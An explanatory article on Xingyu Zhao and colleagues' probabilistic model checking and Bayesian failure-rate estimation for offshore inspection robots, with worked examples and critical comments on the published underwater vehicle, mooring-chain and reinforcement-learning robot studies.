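# Xingyu Zhao's work on probabilistic model checking for robots in extreme environments

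## What problem did this work address, and what is probabilistic model checking?

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random to compute the probability that a stated property holds, such as that a robot finishes its task without breaking down. In 2018 and 2019 Xingyu Zhao, then at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, and colleagues published two studies that applied the method to robots working where people cannot easily go. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) sets out the approach for an underwater vehicle that turns valves, and the 2019 study concerns a drone that inspects an offshore wind farm. Zhao wrote the 2018 paper with Valentin Robu, David Flynn and Fateme Dinmohammadi, of the same engineering school, and the computer scientists Michael Fisher and Matt Webster of the University of Liverpool.

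Funding for both studies came through the Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets (ORCA) Hub. The hub was launched in October 2017 as part of a £93 million British government programme on robotics and artificial intelligence for extreme environments, according to *Verifying Autonomy for Offshore Renewable Energy Applications* (MacDonald, van Stappen and colleagues, 2022), a white paper written partly by people from the hub. Heriot-Watt and the University of Edinburgh led the hub, together with Imperial College London, Liverpool, Oxford and more than 30 industrial partners. Its long-term aim was to let people run, inspect and repair offshore energy production safely from shore. "Certification" in the hub's name covers both the soundness of offshore structures and the fitness of the robots that inspect them, and Zhao's two studies deal with the robots.

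### Robots beyond an operator's reach

Some wind farms lie more than 100 km from land, and the ships that service them are expensive to charter. Underwater inspection vehicles have mostly been connected to a ship by a cable that carries power and the pilot's commands, so a crew still has to go out. MacDonald and colleagues note that remote control is error-prone in fast-changing surroundings, and that the delay on the link and the pilot's reaction time limit how quickly the vehicle can respond. Zhao and colleagues go further, saying that contact with a human operator is often infeasible in such places, so the robot has to adapt to unexpected circumstances by itself.

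A mistake can end the mission and lose the vehicle, which may be very expensive. Worse, the robot works close to the structure it is meant to protect and could damage it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of accidentally puncturing a subsea pipeline. Accidents can result from failed sensors or other hardware, or from software that makes a poor choice in an unpredictable environment. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, a later extension of the work, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) add that many of these missions are one-off tasks or take place in settings the robot has not encountered before. Past performance is therefore a limited guide to how the robot will perform.

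### Certification and self-certification

Regulators usually want a machine certified before it goes into safety-critical service. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 workshop paper that Zhao co-wrote with Fisher, Collins and others, defines certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations. This legal finding means the system is considered safe enough, but doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

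Zhao and colleagues object that current procedures tend to assume a system will meet a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and that the set will stay the same for the life of the system. A robot at sea may violate all three assumptions, because its parts wear, its surroundings change, and the number of situations it could meet is close to infinite. It is also hard to see how anyone would demonstrate that a new kind of autonomous machine meets a target like aviation's, which is typically less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

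In regulatory usage, self-certification means that a manufacturer vouches for its own product. Fisher and colleagues extend the term to a robot that assesses whether it is still within the bounds under which it was certified. They expect the robot to notice when it has left those bounds, or is in danger of leaving them, and to act to keep the problem from getting worse, but not to issue itself a new certificate.

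To do this, the robot needs two descriptions that its software can consult. The safety model comes from the original certification and records the assumptions, expectations and precautions behind the safety argument, in a form the software can compare with the present situation. The self model describes the robot's components and how each should behave. If a sensor should deliver 20 readings a second and the rate drops to 10, a comparison with the self model shows a fault. A sensor that still delivers 20 readings a second but has lost its calibration is harder to catch, so the self model must also describe what plausible data look like. *Certification of Safe and Trusted Robotic Inspection of Assets*, a companion paper from the hub by Dinmohammadi, Flynn and colleagues (Zhao was not an author), calls these two models vital for self-certification. The full architecture has two more models,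 one for the robot's tasks and one for its interactions with people.

Fisher and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drone that must report its flight status to the ground at least once a second. The self model contains the rule that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When health monitoring finds damage to the antenna, the software marks it as not working, and a monitor attached to the safety model deduces that the drone can no longer meet the reporting requirement. The decision-making program then looks for another way to report. The drone may still be able to transmit if only reception has failed, or another component may be able to compensate. If there is no alternative, the drone makes an emergency landing. This was a proposal without a working system. Fisher and colleagues expected engineers to write the monitors by hand at first, since safety cases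 are long, informal documents and extracting the rules automatically would be very complex.

The antenna rule is either satisfied or violated, but many offshore dangers are matters of degree. For example, muddy water raises the risk that an underwater vehicle's propeller will fail, and whether the vehicle should carry on depends on how much the risk has risen. To handle such dangers, the check has to produce a probability.

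### Markov chains and reachability

The first algorithms for this kind of check date from the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that programs with random steps behave correctly. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, who developed the model-checking program PRISM, trace the method's spread to communication protocols, airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft in their 2025 review, *Probabilistic Model Checking*. They observe that the recent trend in robotics has been to use the method to generate a robot's plan of action. Zhao and colleagues use it in the older way, to calculate the risk of a plan that a separate planner has already chosen. They deliberately keep the planner and the check separate so that a fault in one need not be a fault in the other, an approach safety engineers call defence in depth.

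The model is a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the chain reached it, and the probabilities out of any state add up to 1. Here is a small chain for a robot searching for something on the seabed.

| State now | Next state | Transition probability |
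|---|---|---|
| Searching | Succeeded | 0.1 |
| Searching | Unsafe | 0.1 |
| Searching | Searching | 0.8 |
| Unsafe | Failed | f |
| Unsafe | Searching | 1 − f |

"Succeeded" and "Failed" are final states, so a robot that reaches either one stays there. Because history does not matter in this chain, the hundredth step of the search is exactly as likely to succeed as the first. That would be wrong for a robot that sweeps an area methodically and crosses off the parts it has covered. To represent that progress, a modeller has to add states.

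The planner's choices affect the transition probabilities. Suppose the plan is to move at one speed on three quarters of the steps, with a success chance of 0.12 per step, and at another speed on the remaining quarter, with a chance of 0.04. The overall chance per step is 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.1, the figure in the table. Once the plan is fixed, averaging this way produces a Markov chain with no decisions in it.

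A reachability query asks for the probability that the system, from a given starting state, ever arrives in a given set of states. Write S for the chance of eventual success from the searching state, and U for the same chance from the unsafe state. One step of the chain gives two equations:

S = 0.1 + 0.8 × S + 0.1 × U

U = (1 − f) × S

Substituting the second into the first and solving gives S = 1/(1 + f). If the robot fails on one in ten visits to the unsafe state (f = 0.1), it succeeds with probability 1/1.1, or 0.909. Every run of this chain eventually ends in success or failure, so the probability of failure is the remaining 0.091.

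Engineers write such questions in a formal language, Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL), so that they are unambiguous and a program can answer them. A PCTL formula can state that something holds in the next state, or that one condition holds until another comes true, optionally within a set number of steps. It can also attach a required probability to the statement. For example, the formula "With probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually succeeds" is true of the example when f = 0.1. The probability of success within ten steps is only 0.595, because the robot is often still searching at that point. Zhao and colleagues used PRISM, which can either check whether a required probability is met or calculate the probability itself.

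### From a number to a formula

Parametric model checking leaves some transition probabilities as symbols, like f in the example, and returns a formula in them. PRISM and similar tools do this by removing states from the chain one at a time. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022), a survey of the field, explains the procedure.

The tool first removes the unsafe state and replaces each route through it with a direct transition. The searching state then leads to failure with probability 0.1 × f and back to itself with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × (1 − f), which is 0.9 − 0.1 × f. Next, the tool removes this loop. Because the robot cannot search for ever, the tool divides the probability of each remaining exit by the total probability of leaving, 0.1 + 0.1 × f. The probability of success is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 × f), which simplifies to 1/(1 + f), as before.

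An engineer can also use the formula to work out how bad the unsafe state can get before the robot breaks the requirement. The requirement of at least 0.9 holds exactly when f is no more than 1/9, or about 0.111.

It also makes ranges manageable. Nobody knows f exactly, and one of the two estimators in the 2018 paper gives a lower and an upper value for certain transition probabilities, where ordinary methods give a single figure. If f lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the chance of success lies between 0.952 (at f = 0.05) and 0.833 (at f = 0.2), because 1/(1 + f) falls as f rises. The requirement of 0.9 is inside that range, so on this evidence the check cannot settle whether the robot meets it, and a cautious operator would go by the lower figure and refuse.

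Checking only the ends of a parameter's range relies on the result being monotonic, which means that it moves in only one direction as the parameter increases. In many chains it does not. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2025) gives a small example in which the chance of reaching the target is p − p². If p lies between 0.1 and 0.9, both ends give 0.09, so someone who checked only the ends would report that single figure, but the chance at p = 0.5 is 0.25. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) points out that when the result is monotonic in every parameter, one setting of the parameters gives the best case. The opposite setting gives the worst.

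Zhao and colleagues write that the closed formula makes monotonicity easy to analyse. That is fair for a chain with a handful of unknowns, but not for large models. Engelen and colleagues note that checking monotonicity in general is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real values of its variables, and nobody has a fast general method for that.

The formula can also become unwieldy. According to Jansen and colleagues, the effort of computing it grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of parameters. In one of their examples, the formula is a simple product of n factors but has 2^n terms when written out as a sum. In practice, the tools can still handle large models. For a model of an electronic circuit with about 300,000 states, Jansen and colleagues report a formula of 4,640 terms, computed in about 90 seconds.

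Probabilities that looked right at launch may be wrong an hour later, so a robot has to repeat the check during the mission with newly observed data, a practice known as runtime verification. Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli had already warned in *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011) that traditional model-checking tools might not be usable unchanged while a system is running. A full analysis takes time and power, and a battery-powered vehicle has little of either to spare. With the parametric method, engineers do the demanding symbolic analysis before launch, on a computer ashore. The robot carries the finished formulas and only has to put in the latest numbers. In the example, each new check takes one addition and one division.

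A check can also account for the robot's present state with just as little computation, if the engineers store a formula for each possible starting state. From the unsafe state, the chance of success is (1 − f)/(1 + f). When f = 0.1, this is 0.818, compared with 0.909 while the robot is searching normally. However, a stored formula is valid only for the chain that produced it. Fresh data can correct the value of f, but a hazard that nobody included as a state appears in none of the formulas. The model therefore still relies on the assumption of a known list of hazards, which Fisher and colleagues criticise in certification.

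## How can failure probabilities be estimated from little or no failure data?

The robot's onboard formulas need numbers in place of their symbols, and there is more data for some of these numbers than for others. An underwater vehicle may meet muddy water several times on one mission, so its log soon contains enough cases to estimate how often this happens. For catastrophic failures, Zhao and colleagues suggest probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, too low for any feasible amount of testing to produce enough cases to count. They add that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophe, which makes the failure data obsolete. In practice, the usable data therefore contain no catastrophes, and a plain frequency would put the risk at zero. For this reason, the 2018 paper uses one estimator for ordinary setbacks and another for catastrophes.

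### Ordinary setbacks

Both estimators are Bayesian. They combine a prior, which expresses what is believed about an unknown quantity before seeing the data, with observations to give a posterior, which expresses what is believed afterwards. For the transitions out of a state, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads belief over all the sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The engineer supplies a prior estimate p for each transition and a weight w, the number of imaginary observations that the estimate is worth. If k of the n observed transitions from the state are of the kind in question, the posterior estimate is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency:

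posterior = w/(w + n) × p + n/(w + n) × k/n = (w × p + k)/(w + n)

Zhao and colleagues simulated 49 missions of a vehicle that searches for a valve panel at one of two speeds. At the first speed, it made 1,566 transitions from the searching state: 85 to the next stage of the task, 301 to an unsafe state with low visibility, and 1,180 back to searching. The observed frequency of moving to the next stage is 85/1,566, or 0.054. An engineer who had expected 0.1, and gave that expectation the weight of 300 transitions, would now estimate (30 + 85)/(300 + 1,566), or 0.062. If the engineer had expected 0.01 with the same weight, the estimate would be 0.047.

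It is hard to justify either prior over the other, and a single estimate hides an error that then spreads through the rest of the check. The 2018 paper's answer is a set of priors, a technique that Walter and Augustin published in 2009. The engineer gives a range for p and a range for w, and the method returns the lowest and highest posterior estimates that any combination produces:

lower bound = (w × p_low + k)/(w + n), with the largest w if k/n is at least p_low, otherwise the smallest

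upper bound = (w × p_high + k)/(w + n), with the largest w if k/n is at most p_high, otherwise the smallest

With a prior range of 0.01 to 0.1 and a weight of 100 to 300, the 85 transitions out of 1,566 give bounds of 0.047 and 0.062. The true value in the simulation was 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues describe the width of this range as a measure of the estimation error, but it only measures how much the priors still disagree and leaves out sampling error. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 85 out of 1,566 is 0.043 to 0.066, which is wider than the published range. For another of the study's unknown probabilities, the published range of 0.0014 to 0.0032 excludes the true value of 0.001. Those bounds correspond to two events in just under 1,300 transitions, when about 1.3 were expected. The ranges for the other unknowns of this type include the true values.

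### When the data contradict the prior

Prior-data conflict occurs when observations fall outside the range the prior beliefs allowed. Suppose an engineer expects a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, with a weight of 10 to 30.

| Observed | Frequency | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 of 20 | 0.15 | (3 + 3)/50 = 0.12 | (6 + 3)/50 = 0.18 | 0.06 |
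| 16 of 20 | 0.80 | (3 + 16)/50 = 0.38 | (2 + 16)/30 = 0.60 | 0.22 |

Twenty observations narrow the range if they agree with the prior and widen it if they contradict the prior. The widening comes from using a range of weights. If the weight were fixed at 30, 16 out of 20 would give 0.38 to 0.44, which is as wide as the range for 3 out of 20, so the width would not reveal the conflict.

The wider range is a warning, but it may not contain the true value. Here, 0.80 is well above the upper bound of 0.60. The warning also fades as data accumulate. If the same frequency continues to 160 out of 200, the range is 0.71 to 0.77, which is narrower than the original prior range. The widening lasts longer with heavier priors, so if a robot has built up its priors over 49 missions, its bounds could diverge throughout the next mission.

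Early conflicts are often harmless, and Zhao and colleagues compare them to three heads in the first three tosses of a fair coin. They are more interested in conflicts that persist or appear in several places at once. For example, if a sensor fails to register muddy water, the vehicle keeps searching at its normal speed, never finds the panel and never records a move into the low-visibility state. Several observed frequencies then leave their expected ranges together, which could alert the robot that it is wrong about its situation. This argument is based on how the estimator works, and the 2018 paper does not report a simulation of the fault.

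### Catastrophes

Let x be the probability that a transition out of an unsafe state ends in catastrophe. The chance of n transitions without a catastrophe is then (1 − x)^n. When the data contain no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. After 1,000 failure-free transitions, a flat prior gives an estimate of about 1 in 1,000, while a prior with density proportional to x^(−0.99), which favours very small values, gives about 1 in 100,000. Both priors have standard mathematical forms, and the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

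In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this failure is impossible", instead of choosing a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. Researchers developed the method for safety-critical software, and Zhao and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to catastrophic failures in robotics.

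Call the confidence that failure is impossible θ. Strigini and Povyakalo proved in 2013 that the worst prior puts probability θ on x = 0 and all the rest on a single value q. The posterior estimate is then

(1 − θ) × q × (1 − q)^n / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)^n)

Dropping the second term of the denominator can only make the result larger, which leaves (1 − θ)/θ × q × (1 − q)^n. This is greatest when q = 1/(n + 1), and substituting that value gives the bound:

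estimate of x ≤ (1 − θ)/(θ × (n + 1)) × (n/(n + 1))^n

With θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 4.1 in 100,000. The last factor is close to 0.37 for any large n, so ten times as many failure-free transitions make the bound ten times smaller. The stated belief matters just as much, as these bounds in failures per million transitions show:

| Confidence that failure is impossible | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
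|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,660 | 368 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 407 | 41 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 37 | 3.7 | 0.37 |

Raising θ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the bound slightly more than running the robot ten times as long does. In the simulated missions, Zhao and colleagues used θ = 0.9 and estimated a value of 3.2 in 100,000. The true value was 1 in 100,000, so the estimate was conservative.

### What "conservative" guarantees

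With more failure-free data, the same estimate would have been too low to be safe. The bound falls below 1 in 100,000 after about 4,090 failure-free transitions, and a robot whose true probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 has a 96% chance of getting that far without one. The robot has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 transitions safely, after which the bound is less than half the true probability. For any small true probability, the bound with θ = 0.9 falls below the true value at a point that the robot has a 96% chance of reaching safely.

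This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem bounds an average. Suppose a company builds many robots, and nine in ten cannot fail in this way. Among the robots that complete n transitions safely, the average failure probability is no higher than the bound. A robot with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000 is in the other tenth, and the estimate averages its risk with that of the robots that cannot fail this way.

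*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) likewise defines a conservative result narrowly, as the weakest support for a reliability claim that any prior consistent with the stated beliefs can give. Salako and Muhammad (2025) call conservatism "relative, not absolute" in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. It depends on the beliefs, the observations, the statistical model and the claim.

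The conservative method can even reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. A RAND Corporation study had calculated that a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. Under the conservative method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

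Zhao and colleagues also warn that no single prior is the worst for every question. The prior that maximises the expected failure rate is generally not the one that minimises confidence in a required limit, and substituting one for the other always errs towards optimism. The 2018 bound applies only to the expected failure rate. Calculating an operator's confidence that x is below 1 in 10,000, for example, would require a different prior.

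The estimate also depends on the statistical model, in which the term (1 − x)^n treats every transition as an independent trial. Fifty steps in the same patch of muddy water are unlikely to be independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a large effect on conservative results.

### After a failure

The 2018 estimator gives no useful result if a catastrophe occurs. A single failure rules out x = 0, and the assessor has stated no other belief about x, so the worst case is a robot that is almost certain to fail. Salako and Muhammad show that to get a useful result after a failure, the assessor must state beliefs about several ranges of the probability.

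Their analysis also bears on the argument that a redesign makes old failure data obsolete. They discuss a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who found that discarding the test record after a repair can be less cautious than keeping it. Suppose testing must show that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a flat prior, this takes 4,602 demands without failure. If the program fails on the 1,000th demand and is repaired, an assessor who starts afresh requires another 4,602 failure-free demands, while one who keeps the record and gives no credit for the repair requires another 8,229.

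Evidence from an old version can also support a new one, provided the assessor states how likely the new version is to be no worse. In the 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has already driven the 69 million miles needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the assessor no longer has a direct belief about the new version's safety and must infer it from a comparison.

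### The extension to continuous time

The belief that failure is impossible is reasonable for software, since a program may contain no fault, but it is much harder to defend for a propeller. In the 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible failure rate above zero, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. An engineer can more easily defend a belief that the failure rate is below some limit.

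The later extension, which Zhao and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2023, starts from beliefs of that form and uses continuous time instead of steps. The unknown is now a rate λ, such as failures per hour, and the chance of no event in time t is e^(−λt). The assessor divides the possible rates into any number of ranges and gives each a probability. Industrial safety standards already use such ranges. For example, IEC 61508 grades a safety function by whether its probability of failure on demand lies between 0.01 and 0.1, between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on.

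From these partial priors, Zhao and colleagues derive a lower and an upper bound on the posterior estimate; the 2018 method gave only an upper bound. The lower bound lets the method also cover welcome events that happen at most once, such as completing a difficult task. They call all such one-off events singular. To find the upper bound, they prove that the worst prior puts all the probability of each range on a single rate within it, then use a computer to search for the worst set of rates. For two or three ranges, they also give formulas quick enough for a robot to evaluate during a mission.

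Consider two ranges, with probability θ that the rate is at most ε. Working out the theorem's maximum for this case gives

upper bound = ε + K/t

where K depends only on θ and is about 0.28 for θ = 0.5 and 0.039 for θ = 0.9. As the failure-free time grows, the second term vanishes and the bound levels off at ε. However long the robot runs without failure, the data cannot rule out a rate of exactly ε, and the assessor never claimed that the rate was lower. The quick formula levels off higher, at ε/θ, because it discards part of the denominator to save computation. With ε at 1 in 5,000 and θ = 0.5, it settles at 1 in 2,500, twice the exact value.

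For ordinary events, the extension still uses a set of priors, but their weight is in units of time instead of a number of observations. Zhao and colleagues tested this estimator on a true rate of 3, using some prior ranges that contained 3 and others that missed it. When the range missed the true rate and the weights were high, the estimates needed many more observations to approach it. For example, with a prior range of 4 to 5 and a weight of 1,500 to 2,500, seeing 3,000 events in 1,000 units of time gives bounds of 3.6 and 4.4 on the estimated rate. If events continue at exactly 3 per unit of time, the lower bound moves towards 3 but never reaches it.

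### Do the intervals contain the true rate?

Zhao and colleagues' theorem for singular events bounds the posterior means that assessors with different priors would calculate. The true rate may lie outside these bounds, so the theorem does not support their statement that "the ground truth rate values are within the estimated intervals".

An assessor might be 90% confident that a failure rate is at most one per million hours when the true rate is ten per million. The upper bound then falls below the true rate after about 4,400 failure-free hours, and the chance of going that long without a failure is 96%. The interval can also be too high. If the assessor names three ranges and gives the lowest two equal probability, the lower bound starts near half the upper limit of the lowest range. A true rate of a tenth of that limit is in the lowest range but below the interval. The published evaluation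 for singular events plots how the bounds change with failure-free time under different prior beliefs, but does not measure how often they contain a known rate.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even partial priors can be hard to obtain. They point to the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion systematically, and to reference class forecasting, which starts from the record of similar past projects. Building the model also requires specialist knowledge of the robot and its surroundings.

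They are also concerned about computing time, since a more complex robot or environment brings more unknowns to estimate during the mission. Their demonstration simulated a vehicle that cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. The estimators took a negligible share of the computing time. Model checking took almost all of it, because the vehicle had 64 possible plans to compare at the first of six chains, and each additional chain would double that number.

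## What did the underwater vehicle study build and find?

The vehicle in the 2018 paper has to find a panel of underwater valves and turn the handles to a required configuration. Zhao and colleagues took the scenario from PANDORA, a European Union project on underwater vehicles that can keep working in very uncertain conditions. The vehicle carries electric manipulators, stereo cameras and a purpose-built tool with its own camera and sensors for force and torque. Muddy water, a strong current, a blocked valve or an object in front of the panel can disrupt the job.

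### Six states in three layers

The model covers the operation of a single valve.

| Layer | State | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Searching | The vehicle looks for the panel at one of two speeds |
| Normal operation | Valves found | The vehicle has detected the valves |
| Normal operation | Success | The operation is complete |
| Unsafe | Low visibility | The vehicle is in muddy water and keeps to a safe speed |
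| Failure | Ordinary failure | The mission fails without a catastrophe |
| Failure | Catastrophe | The mission ends in a catastrophic failure |

A searching vehicle can find the valves, run into muddy water or keep searching. In muddy water it usually stays where it is or resumes searching, but every step carries a small risk of failure. It can reach the failure states only from an unsafe state, so an engineer would have to add an unsafe state to model a sudden motor fault in clear water.

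The top layer comes from the planner. A planner that works with states, actions and probabilities already has a model of normal operation, and fixing its policy turns that model into a Markov chain. The other two layers come from two established safety analysis methods. Failure mode, mechanism and effect analysis lists how each part can fail, why, and with what consequences. Fault tree analysis starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

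Zhao and colleagues keep the check separate from the planner, but it is only partly independent because its top layer comes from the planner's model. New data can correct a wrong probability in that layer, but a state missing from the planner's model may also be missing from the check.

### Before and during the mission

The check calculates the probability that the vehicle will complete its mission and the probability of a catastrophe. Before launch, it covers the next mission, which begins in the searching state, and during a mission it covers the rest of that mission, starting from the vehicle's present state.

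In the first stage, engineers build the layered model around the planner's policy. PRISM then derives a formula for each answer, and the engineers check whether each formula is monotonic. The estimates that go into the formulas come from experts, laboratory simulations and earlier missions.

Once the vehicle is under way, a monitor counts its transitions, the estimators update their estimates of the unknowns, and an on-board program recalculates both probabilities. If a requirement no longer holds, the vehicle can abort the mission or restart it with a repaired policy. Zhao and colleagues leave designing these responses to other work. Their experiment sets no required level for either probability, so it never triggers a response.

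For the experiment, the researchers chose true values for eight transition probabilities and used PRISM to simulate missions. In each of the 49 earlier missions, the planner chose the first speed with a probability picked at random between 62.5% and 87.5%, to imitate a planner that changes its policy. In the 50th mission, that probability was 75%.

Before that mission, the check gave a probability of success between 0.857 and 0.961 and a probability of catastrophe between 0.000796 and 0.00155, or roughly 1 in 1,260 to 1 in 650. Nearly all the predicted failures were therefore non-catastrophic.

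During the mission, both ranges widened for the first 100 steps, partly because the vehicle's results when searching for the valves at the first speed conflicted with its earlier experience. At step 101 it found them at that speed, and the ranges began to narrow. The estimated chance of success jumped whenever the vehicle reached the "valves found" state, where it was closer to finishing.

Zhao and colleagues picked this mission as an illustration because it was relatively long, with 522 transitions. The published counts and estimates imply that the earlier missions averaged only about 70 transitions from the searching and low-visibility states combined. Many probably ended before step 101, so on a mission of ordinary length the operator might see the ranges widen but not narrow.

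### How close were the answers?

Zhao and colleagues do not compare the ranges they calculated before the mission with the true probabilities of success and catastrophe. A rough comparison is possible because every failure starts from low visibility. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the expected number of steps from that state multiplied by the probability of catastrophe on each step. At the estimated 3.2 in 100,000 per step, the published range implies about 25 to 48 such steps per mission. At the true value of 1 in 100,000, the same number of steps gives a probability between 0.00025 and 0.00048.

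The published lower figure, 0.000796, is above that entire range because the conservative estimator produces a single pessimistic value, which the check used at both ends. The published range shows how the risk varies with the other unknowns, and its lower end is not a lower bound on the risk. The upper end still works as a cautious figure, but an operator who required a risk below 1 in 2,000 would reject this vehicle even though it meets the requirement.

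The estimated probability of success was also pessimistic. In low visibility, the true probability of an ordinary failure is 0.001 per step. Over 25 to 50 steps, such a failure occurs in 2.5% to 5% of missions, so the true probability of success is between about 0.95 and 0.975, which overlaps only the top of the published range. This failure probability was the only unknown whose estimated range missed the true value. Its prior range, 0.001 to 0.01, lay almost entirely above the true value.

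The mission data came from the simulator, although Zhao and colleagues say in the abstract that they demonstrate the approach "using data from a real-world deployment" of underwater vehicles. The link to a real deployment is that information from PANDORA guided the choice of true values. The simulated vehicle also followed the same kind of Markov model that the check assumes, so the experiment could test how well the estimators recover probabilities but could not expose a missing hazard or a risk that builds up over time.

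Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more case studies. They also warn that, in practice, incomplete safety analysis could leave the lower layers unsound, and a model with too many unknowns would demand too much from the experts and the vehicle's sensors.

### When conditions change

All 50 missions used the same true values. Zhao and colleagues discuss two situations in which the vehicle's experience would no longer apply, but do not report simulating either.

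In one case, the probability of returning from low visibility to the search rises from 0.3 to 0.8 per step. They attribute the change to a large body of muddy water, which seems reversed, since a larger muddy area should make the vehicle less likely to get out on any given step. Their argument only requires the value to change, in either direction. Because the change conflicts with past experience, the bounds would keep diverging and the answers about the mission would become less certain.

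Whether the bounds would diverge depends on the weights given to past experience. Under the paper's updating rule, the weight grows by one with each observation, so after 49 missions the weights for low visibility would run from about 1,400 to 1,600. If the vehicle then made 50 transitions from low visibility and 40 of them led back to the search, the estimated range would move from 0.27–0.33 to 0.29–0.35. The range would be no wider than before, so an operator watching for widening would miss the change. The range did widen early in the published mission, which suggests that its priors had smaller weights or a broader spread of weights. Zhao and colleagues do not report the weights they used during the mission.

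In the other situation, the failed sensor does not register muddy water. Several estimates then conflict with the data at once, but a vehicle searching clear water far from the panel would record the same data. The vehicle could therefore respond to the conflict by being careful, but could not determine from it what was wrong.

### Cleaning the mooring chains

The 2023 extension used the check to make decisions. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a water jet. Each cleaning attempt can succeed, fail harmlessly or cause catastrophic damage to the vehicle or the chain. After a harmless failure, the vehicle can try again or move on.

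Before every attempt, the vehicle compares plans that specify which of the remaining chains to clean. A plan is feasible if the probability of catastrophic damage is at most 5% and the plan is expected to use no more than the energy the vehicle has left. The vehicle chooses the feasible plan that cleans the most chains and breaks ties at random.

Every plan considered at chain 3 includes cleaning that chain. The plans differ only in which of chains 4, 5 and 6 are also cleaned, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans.

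| Attempt at chain 3 | Feasible plans | Plan chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 8 | Plan 1, which cleans all three later chains | Failed |
| Second | 2 to 8 | Plan 3, at random from the three that skip one later chain | Failed |
| Third | 4 to 8 | Plan 5, the only feasible plan left that skips just one | Succeeded |

A failed cleaning attempt can make plans infeasible for two reasons. It uses energy, which leaves less for the later chains. It is also evidence that cleaning is unreliable, so the expected number of attempts rises, and each attempt carries some chance of damage. If no plan is feasible, the vehicle skips the chain. Skipping reduces the risk on this mission, but the operator has to send another vehicle or a crew to finish the work.

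Zhao and colleagues count 64 plans at chain 1, which is every combination of two options for six chains (2^6). Half of those plans skip chain 1, and under the rule used at chain 3, the vehicle does not need to check them. That would leave 32 plans at chain 1, and 16 at chain 2 instead of the reported 32. The project's web page, *Offshore infrastructure maintenance*, uses the smaller count when it explains the eight plans at chain 3.

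The 5% limit is only as reliable as the estimated rate of damage. The simulated assessor is about 88% confident that this rate is below roughly 1 in 100 million per unit of time, and puts another 10% on rates up to about 1 in 10 million. That leaves up to 2% for higher rates, with no maximum. In the extension's theorem, the upper bound at first depends mainly on the size of this remainder, and hardly at all on the very low rates the assessor considers most likely. If the remainder is 2%, the bound is about 0.0075/t after t units of time without damage, and it stays above 1 in 10 million until t reaches about 75,000.

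In the published mission, the vehicle changed its plans as intended, but a single mission cannot show whether it keeps to the limit. Using test results alone, 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of missions end in catastrophic damage would require 59 missions in a row without such damage.

### Robots that learn their own policy

In the valve-turning study, the planner's policy was known. A robot trained by deep reinforcement learning has a neural network that has learned by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and engineers cannot derive a Markov chain directly from the network. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) instead built the chain from observed behaviour. They used a small wheeled robot that steers around obstacles to a goal, in simulation and in a laboratory.

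The researchers classified each moment of a run by the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle. A distance of more than 3 metres meant negligible risk, three closer bands meant increasing levels of risk, and a crash was the catastrophic state. They then counted how often the robot moved from one level to another. The results stabilised after about 300 runs, so they used 300 for each later test.

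PRISM calculated several scores from this chain. Safety was the probability that a run ended without a crash. Robustness was the probability of completing the mission after entering the closest band. Resilience measured how close a successful run stayed to a route of negligible risk. Detection measured how soon the robot reached the closest band, and reaching it sooner gave a higher score, on the reasoning that a disturbance is easier to notice when its effects appear early.

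Resilience and detection stabilised during the first 300 training episodes but did not improve. Dong and colleagues attributed this to the reward, which did not account for either. Early in training, the robot was very cautious, so its safety score was high even though it rarely reached the goal.

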